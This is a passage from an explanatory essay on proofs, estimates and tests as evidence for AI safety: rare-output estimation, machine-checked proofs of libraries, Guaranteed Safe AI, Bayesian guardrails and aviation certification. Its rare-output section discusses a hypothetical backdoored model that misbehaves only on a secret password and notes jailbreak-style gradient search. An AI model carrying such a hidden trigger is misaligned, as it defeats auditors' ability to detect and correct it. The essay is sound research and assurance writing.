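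It is doubtful at present that the method can be applied to real language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10¹⁴ combinations of three tokens, and real models have many layers and components that the models studied lack. Gross and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty, which they call compounding structureless noise. One table in their models is the product of several smaller ones and follows a single pattern almost perfectly. When they simplified each smaller table and assumed that the parts left out combined in the worst possible way, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

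The leftover errors probably cancel out in practice, but a proof has to include the reason. If 1,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 32, whereas the worst case is 1,000. There may be no short explanation for why the worst case doesn't happen, except that nothing caused the signs to match. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for the typical case instead of the worst case.

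### Estimates that give up proof

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing this alternative. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalising the "presumption of independence", which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The result is a heuristic estimate, which is a number supported by an argument and can be revised by further arguments.

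The two-input network from earlier shows how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ be random numbers between −1 and 1. The chance that x₁ + x₂ is above 1 is 1/8, and so is the chance that x₁ − x₂ is. If we presume these two events are independent, we estimate a 1/64 chance that both happen. But the two expressions add up to 2x₁, which never exceeds 2, so they cannot both be above 1. Once someone notices this, the estimate falls to 0. A proof would never have needed correcting, but it could not have given a number before anyone noticed the connection.

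Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew input tokens independently from simple sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often the model's top prediction would be a particular token. For each model and source, they used 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The measurements are rough for the rarest tokens, since an event with probability one in a billion happens only about four times in that many runs. Each estimation method was allowed only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which ordinary sampling almost always misses the target token and so gives an estimate of 0.

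They compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source q, chosen to make the target token more common, and corrects for the change:

P(target) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the model outputs the target, otherwise 0],

where p(x) is the original probability of input x. If the inputs that trigger the target have a total probability of one in a million under p and one in ten under q, about 6,500 of the 65,536 runs will be hits, and each hit counts as 0.00001. The average is one in a million, as it should be. Wu and Hilton built q with the same kind of gradient search that attackers use to find jailbreaks.

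Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a target output without searching for an input that triggers it. Its main version records the activations just before the model's last layer for a set of random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent, so it can pair every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

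Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever its search fails. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret 20-token password, no search is likely to find the password, and importance sampling will estimate the probability of misbehavior as 0. A method that uses the model's internal numbers might in principle detect the hidden behavior, but these experiments don't show that it would.

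The results also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw output with a curve fitted to tokens with known probabilities, which an assessor of a large model would not have. Their scoring rule penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. The penalty is about 992 for an estimate 1,000 times too low and 5.9 for one 1,000 times too high. This suits safety work up to a point, but an estimate that is always too high wastes an auditor's time.

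*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes new scoring rules for this reason and finds faults in both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns 0. Extrapolation mostly overestimates, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. For example, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are exactly uncorrelated but not independent, and the estimate of 1.6% was too high.

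The 2026 paper instead breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches a first score level, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on through eight levels, the event has a probability of one in 100 million, but each step only requires finding one-in-ten cases. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to the event. In the password example, the model may respond to an input with 19 correct tokens just as it does to one with none.

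A heuristic estimate can be too high or too low by any amount, so an assessor cannot use it in place of a bound. The only reason to trust such an estimate is the method's accuracy on questions with known answers, which has so far been tested only on models with at most a few layers and outputs one token long.

### Proofs about the software around the model

A language model runs inside ordinary programs that read files, unpack data, decode images and enforce permissions. People wrote those programs to do specific jobs, so their failures are much easier to define than the model's. A proof that an image decoder never writes outside its memory holds whichever model uses the decoder, but it doesn't cover the model's description of the image.

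Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, where verifying about 8,700 lines of code took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company.

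The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications stating that no input meeting certain conditions causes a crash, whereas the tests had covered only particular inputs. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them.

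The attempt exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which a fuzzer would rarely try. In a decompression program, a counter could drop below zero and make the program write outside its memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected versions.

Nobody is going to read proofs as long as these. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a figure equivalent to about 750,000 lines per entry point, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. Either way, the length matters less than it may seem, because Rocq checks every step, as the independent checker does for Marabou's proofs.

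The guarantee still depends on Rocq itself and on everything the proof assumes, including the formal description of the processor, the model of the operating system and the specifications that Claude derived from the fuzz tests. Because the proof is about machine code, it does not depend on the compiler, but it covers only the exact program it describes.

According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic says that verified software can still contain errors and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof. The work covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. Most servers use other kinds of processor and run many threads. A company that compiles the same library for its own servers therefore benefits from the bug fixes, but no proof covers its copy of the program.

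The specifications deserve the closest look. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, describe an error a language model made when writing one. The model was asked to formalise the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false step became a theorem that a checker would accept. In another study they cite, an agent's formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

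An assessor can catch the crudest version of this fault by asking for one real input that satisfies all of a proof's conditions. Anthropic's approach also starts from existing fuzz tests, which leaves less room for invention than starting from scratch. But fuzz tests mostly detect crashes, and a program can do the wrong thing without crashing.

A separate Anthropic experiment suggests that finding bugs through proofs depends heavily on knowing what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. It found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. Part of the difference may be that the rule also hints at where to look.

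The tools that a verified program relies on can also fail. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the system used to verify the library. The theorem about zlib did not cover the runtime, but the program depended on it to run.

Cryptography allows a different kind of proof, which shows which model produced a reply but not whether the reply is harmful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic and its collaborators tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. That model is more than five million times the size of the ViT networks. A proof at this scale is possible because it covers a single run instead of every input in a set.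 An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that a provider is serving the model the evaluator tested. The comparison of bits described earlier can provide only indirect evidence of this.

The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing it takes roughly 72 times as much GPU time as generating the reply normally, so a provider would probably produce proofs for only a small random sample of its replies.

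## Weighing proofs and tests in an assurance case

Even a machine-checked proof about software assumes that the hardware, the specification and the surrounding programs are correct. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether such a proof can be evidence about a physical system.

### Proof as evidence about a machine

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem mainly because other mathematicians read its proof, use it and compare it with what they already know. Proofs about programs, they argued, are long and dull, so nobody reads them and mistakes survive. They concluded that verifying programs could not produce the kind of confidence that mathematics does.

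Proof checkers, such as the one that checked Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, have since resolved most of this objection. It still applies to specifications, which people must read and which can also be long and dull.

James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988, that a proof about an algorithm cannot alone establish what a running program will do. He argued that logic can settle questions about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and a faulty chip can make it behave in ways the proof rules out. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that Fetzer had attacked a claim that verification researchers didn't make. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world.

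Barwise's view seems right, and bridges are a good example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this by calculating the forces in a model of the bridge, testing the steel and adding a safety margin, not by proving that bridges cannot fall. A proof about a program can be evidence in the same way, as long as somebody tests its assumptions.

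In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

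An earlier test of C compilers had a similar result. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs and found bugs in every compiler they tried. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, the bugs they found were in parts the proof did not cover. They found no wrong translations by the verified part in about six years of processor time.

These studies support both sides to some extent. The proofs eliminated the kinds of error they covered, and the remaining errors were where Fetzer would have expected them. The studies also show testers where to look first. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that mainly tests the boundary between verified and unverified code and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

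### Failure rates that tests cannot reach

Aviation authorities usually require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing alone cannot feasibly establish such a rate for software, essentially because it would take billions of hours under the zero-failure rule.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year by asking what a failure-free record lets people predict. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

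t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failing. Showing that the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in 100 million, or one in a billion per hour, would take about a billion hours without failure. A shorter record is enough only if the assessor already had good reason, from something other than the tests, to think the system very reliable.

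Building two systems helps less with this limit than it seems to, because their failures may not be independent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². But in a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written separately from one specification, on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, presumably because some cases are hard for every programmer. Butler and Finelli added that testing for independence at such low failure rates takes as long as testing the complete system.

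### Using a proof to raise the chance of perfection

Littlewood and John Rushby found a way round the independence problem in 2012. Their method applies to a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex, and tests give its probability of failure on a demand, p_A. Channel B is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all, and p_B is the probability that it does contain one. Then

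P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This doesn't require assuming that the channels fail on different demands. B either contains a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives, so a difficult demand can't make a fault more likely. B never fails if it has no faults, and the formula is based on the assumption that a faulty B fails every time A does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless train has a neural network that looks for obstacles in camera images and a short, verified program that brakes when a radar reading drops too low. The network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. The assessor reads the proof and its specification, tests the boundary code, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the program contains a fault. The probability that both miss an obstacle is at most 1 in 100,000. If the assessor knew only that the program misses 1 obstacle in 100, that probability could be as high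 as 1 in 1,000, because the program might miss every obstacle that the network does.

The proof contributes by lowering p_B, so the definition of "fault" matters. p_B has to cover errors in the specification and in unverified code, and Fonseca and colleagues found such errors in systems whose proofs were otherwise good.

The two channels can also share a mistake, such as a wrong figure for the train's braking distance. If C is the probability of a mistake that defeats both, Littlewood and Rushby's limit becomes

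C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

If C is 1 in 1,000, the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 990. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared mistake, so a better proof about channel B would barely reduce it.

Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo extended this kind of reasoning to single components in 2013. Suppose an assessor gives a component a probability θ of having no faults, and it then passes 10,000 independent tests. If it has a fault, the assessor assumes whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. The probability that the next demand fails is then at most about 1 in 36,000 if θ is 50%, 1 in 250,000 if θ is 90% and 1 in 2.7 million if θ is 99%. The probability that the component never fails, however long people use it, is at least θ. No number of tests could establish that bound alone.

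Neither method helps much with a typical image classifier. A network that mislabels 46% of unaltered photographs certainly has faults, so p_B is 1. The methods suit a small controller, a monitor or a filter with a precise specification. The value of θ also remains a matter of judgement, because verified systems are too few and too different for anyone to count how many turned out to be perfect.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

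Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply proof to much more general systems. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification within the model. They grade approaches to each of these three parts by how much safety each approach would give if it worked.

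| Part | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
| Specification, 0 to 7 | 1: a panel of people judging by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
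| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

The aircraft and car models in closed-loop verification are harder to place on this scale than the paper suggests. The paper puts models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, but level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from physics, and nobody has such a proof for the equation x + u in the lane example. Engineers accept equations like that because they have tested them.

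Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that a sufficiently capable adversary will find any vulnerability, so estimates of how rare vulnerabilities are give no protection. Because proofs are hard to find but easy to check, people could let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof. In comments published online, Omohundro says the only practical source of this assurance is formal models, together with designs that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break.

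The guarantee holds only for the specified class, and attackers have broken into verified systems by going outside it. Some did so through the hardware, for example by reading one part of a memory chip so often that bits flipped in the part next to it. The proofs had assumed that memory keeps its contents. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting from simple hardware with proofs based on physics and building everything else on top, including sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. Each layer removes some assumptions, but an adversary can still look for an assumption to exploit in the lowest layer.

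### The objection about the world model

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, says that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. His main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that it only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

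He also argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and the VNN-COMP results support this. His claim that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to floating-point networks is too strong, because Murray found false certificates on ordinary networks only at distances far smaller than the usual ones.

Andrew Dickson makes the objection at greater length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He expects guarantees only about rough approximations of the world, over short periods. Precise predictions would need detailed data about the starting state as well as a good model. In one of his examples, the Perseverance Mars lander, the proof covered bugs in the onboard software but not the landing itself or a defective transistor.

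*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model and replies that a model can be right without being exact. A model used only to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't need to predict the exact temperature or have complete data about the starting state. It needs to be sound, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification for each one.

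This meets the demand for precision, but a model that allows more behaviour may support fewer guarantees. Suppose a car's world model lets a pedestrian run in any direction at up to 8 metres per second. Within two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 16 metres, so a car that must provably avoid all those positions could hardly drive down a street. Assuming a narrower range of movement makes the car useful again, but only evidence about pedestrians can justify that assumption.

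The same reply cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simple model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. As the reply admits, nobody has a certified limit on the model's error, so the example shows that simple models can be useful but not that they can support a guarantee. The reply recommends a runtime monitor and a backup controller for cases where the model is wrong.

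It also defends short guarantees. In the earlier example of a model that might be wrong at any step, a proof over 10 steps instead of 1,000 would raise the probability of safety from 37% to 99%. An operator could verify 10 steps at a time and shut the system down if the next verification fails. This works only where shutting down is safe, as it is for a chatbot but not for an aircraft in flight.

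Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This shows at most that such a model can exist. It might exist only as billions of numbers inside the dangerous system, where nobody can audit it. A verifier also has to bound the results of every plan the system might choose, while an attacker has to predict the result of only one.

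Learned world models don't yet close that gap. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that a world model that predicts accurately can still lead to unsafe decisions through errors in memory, planning or feedback. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models which people can also analyse formally, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the error of the learned abstraction. The paper presents this proposal as a vision of what might be possible.

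The dispute over DNA synthesis is partly about which property to prove. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that synthesis machines should prove their DNA safe for humans, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, and every sequence within a stated number of changes from a listed one. Biologists would have to judge whether the list includes everything dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

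A reply to Dickson on the page of his article suggests building only systems whose safety people can verify. Programmers already do this when they restrict themselves to programs that provably finish, although no method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Some useful abilities may be impossible to build this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that a physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep its advantage at tasks whose method people can't write down, so the risks of using it there would remain.

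Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to produce, and Anthropic's work on 123 libraries is good evidence that it will. But those proofs needed only a model of a processor and an operating system, both of which people designed and documented. They are weak evidence that anyone can build an equally reliable model of a hospital or an economy.

### Bounds on harm when the true model is unknown

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their guardrail uses many theories about the world rather than a single world model. It updates the probability of each theory as data arrive and blocks an action if a theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm.

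One way to decide which theories remain plausible uses a fact about Bayesian updating. The probability assigned to the true theory may fall by bad luck, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its starting value, however much data arrives.

Suppose there are three theories, which start out equally likely, and δ is 5%. The true one then stays above 5% of 1/3, or about 1.7%, with 95% probability. After some data, the theories have these invented values:

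| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

Theory C is below 1.7%, so the guardrail can discard it. The remaining theories predict at most a 2% chance of harm, so with 95% confidence the action's chance of harm is at most 2%. Before the data ruled out C, the limit would have been 90%.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, so the objection about world models still applies, but to the whole list instead of one model. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory but weakens the bound. With a million equally likely theories, the guardrail can discard only those with a probability below 5 in 100 million, and one of the many that remain will probably predict disaster for almost any action.

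Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails in a simulated gambling game in which an agent chooses between arms with different payoffs. A payoff above a set level counts as an explosion. This problem is small enough for a computer to calculate the probabilities of the theories exactly. For a realistic world model, a neural network would have to approximate them, and the bound would have to allow for the network's error. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the mathematics than for any claim about a product.

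### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of Dalrymple's affiliations on the 2024 paper, funds the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) planned work on theory, a single large award for machine learning, and a separate area for applications. After feedback, ARIA brought the first call for applications forward so that users' needs could shape the requirements sooner.

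ARIA's later *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* sets out two main areas of work. The first is long-term, speculative work on theory and infrastructure for formal methods that use AI. The second pays teams to apply what already works to important real problems. The stated goal is still ambitious, with AI trusted to work in areas where people now have to supervise every step. But the second area should produce examples of guarantees on real systems that others can examine, which critics have asked for.

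According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the research organisation RAND published a report in June 2026 on a narrower question, whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Like the libraries that Claude verified, this infrastructure is ordinary software and hardware with fairly clear specifications. A proof about it could make it harder to steal a model's weights or tamper with them, even if no one can prove that the model behaves well.

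### What certifiers ask for

Certifiers ask for both proof and testing, so they have mostly avoided the argument over which is better. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, developers must meet objectives for requirements, design, code and tests, with more objectives for software whose failure could cause more harm. They don't have to calculate a failure rate for the software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets a developer meet some objectives with formal analysis instead of tests, provided that the method is sound and the developer justifies each assumption. Tests on the target computer remain necessary, which in effect addresses Fetzer's objection that a proof about a program can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave.

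Neural networks fit this scheme badly, since nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wrote separate guidance on "learning assurance". In the 2024 edition, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent them, provide numerical bounds on how well the network generalises, and give evidence that it is stable under small changes. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments.

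In their 2023 report on the ForMuLA project, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined what formal methods can contribute. Their main example is a network that uses measurements of a mechanical bearing's condition to estimate how much longer it will last. One kind of property requires that small changes in the measurements do not change the estimate much. Another requires that the estimate does not rise when the measurements show more damage. An engineer can state both without knowing how long any particular bearing will last. But a network that predicts 1,000 hours for every bearing would satisfy both, so accuracy tests are still essential.

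ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness, including how to state properties such as stability and how to choose and apply a method. It doesn't set a pass mark, so a company can follow it and still prove something useless, such as stability over pixel changes too small to matter.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what makes formal verification good evidence: the proofs are sound, the tools are qualified, the verified model corresponds to the implemented system, the assumptions are traceable, and the properties can be shown to cover what is critical. When a safety case relies on expert opinion instead, the paper requires varied expertise, open reasoning and an explicit statement of how far the experts agree. The same requirements should apply to the probability that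 a proof is wrong, because that number is an expert opinion too.

### A worked entry

The table shows how one entry in an assurance case might look for a driverless shuttle on a fenced industrial site. It extends the earlier lane example, and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On marked lanes, at normal speed, the shuttle gets 2 metres or more from the centre of its lane on fewer than 1 in 50,000 journeys. |
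| Proof | For every measured position within 1.1 metres of the centre, the network's correction is within 0.05 metres of −0.5 times that position. |
| Conditions | The position sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 metres. The steering has 0.8 to 1.2 times its assumed strength. Bumps and wind move the shuttle by at most 0.1 metres per step. |
| Computed bound | Allowing 0.001 metres for rounding, a shuttle within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.79 metres at the next step. |
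| Tests of the proof | The verifier gave no false proofs on SoundnessBench. A second verifier with no shared libraries agreed. Outputs from the shuttle's computer matched the verified copy to within 0.001 metres on 10,000 inputs. |
| Tests of the conditions | Each condition held in 30,000 independent trials on test equipment, each as demanding as a journey. |
| Tests of the whole system | The shuttle stayed within 1 metre on 300 independent journeys. A separate monitor with its own sensor stopped it safely in all 300 staged faults. |
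| Remaining assumptions | The trials, journeys and staged faults resemble real use. The lane markings are in the right place. The shuttle does not swing wide between steps. |

The computed bound comes from the worst combination of conditions. The shuttle is 1 metre from the centre, but the sensor reports 0.9. The network should output a correction of 0.45 metres, but its own error and rounding can reduce this by 0.051, to 0.399. Weak steering reduces it further, to about 0.319, and a bump adds 0.1 in the wrong direction. The new position is 1 − 0.319 + 0.1, or about 0.78 metres. Since that is less than 1, the same calculation applies at every later step, and the shuttle stays within 1 metre as long as the conditions hold.

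The zero-failure rule implies that each condition fails on at most 1 in 10,000 journeys, so at least one of the three fails on at most 3 in 10,000. The monitor misses at most 1% of faults, which brings the risk to 3 in a million per journey. The assessor also allows a 1% chance that the proof is wrong. If it is, the road tests still show that the vehicle leaves its lane on at most 1% of journeys, and the monitor misses at most 1% of those departures. This adds 1 in a million, so the total risk is at most 4 in a million, or 1 in 250,000.

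Each of the five test limits has 95% confidence, so the confidence that all five are right could be as low as 75%. Raising the confidence of each limit to 99% makes the overall confidence at least 95%. It also increases the total to about 1 in 107,000, which still meets the claim.

Without the proof, the assessor would have only the road tests and the monitor, and the limit would be 1 in 10,000. The proof helps because testing steering and sensors on a bench is much cheaper than testing whole journeys on a road. If the evidence about the conditions came only from the same 300 journeys, the proof would not improve the limit.

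The proof is also useful when the developer retrains the network. The road tests have to start again, but the bench tests remain valid because they concern the steering and the sensors. The developer can run the verifier on the new weights and repeat 300 journeys. Without the proof, the developer would need about 7,500 journeys for every new version to reach 1 in 250,000 with road tests and the same monitor.

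The least certain part of the entry is the list of remaining assumptions, which has no numbers. A misplaced lane marking would mislead the network, and it would also mislead the monitor if both measure from the paint. If that happened on 1 journey in 10,000, the claim would be false, even with a valid proof and no test failures.
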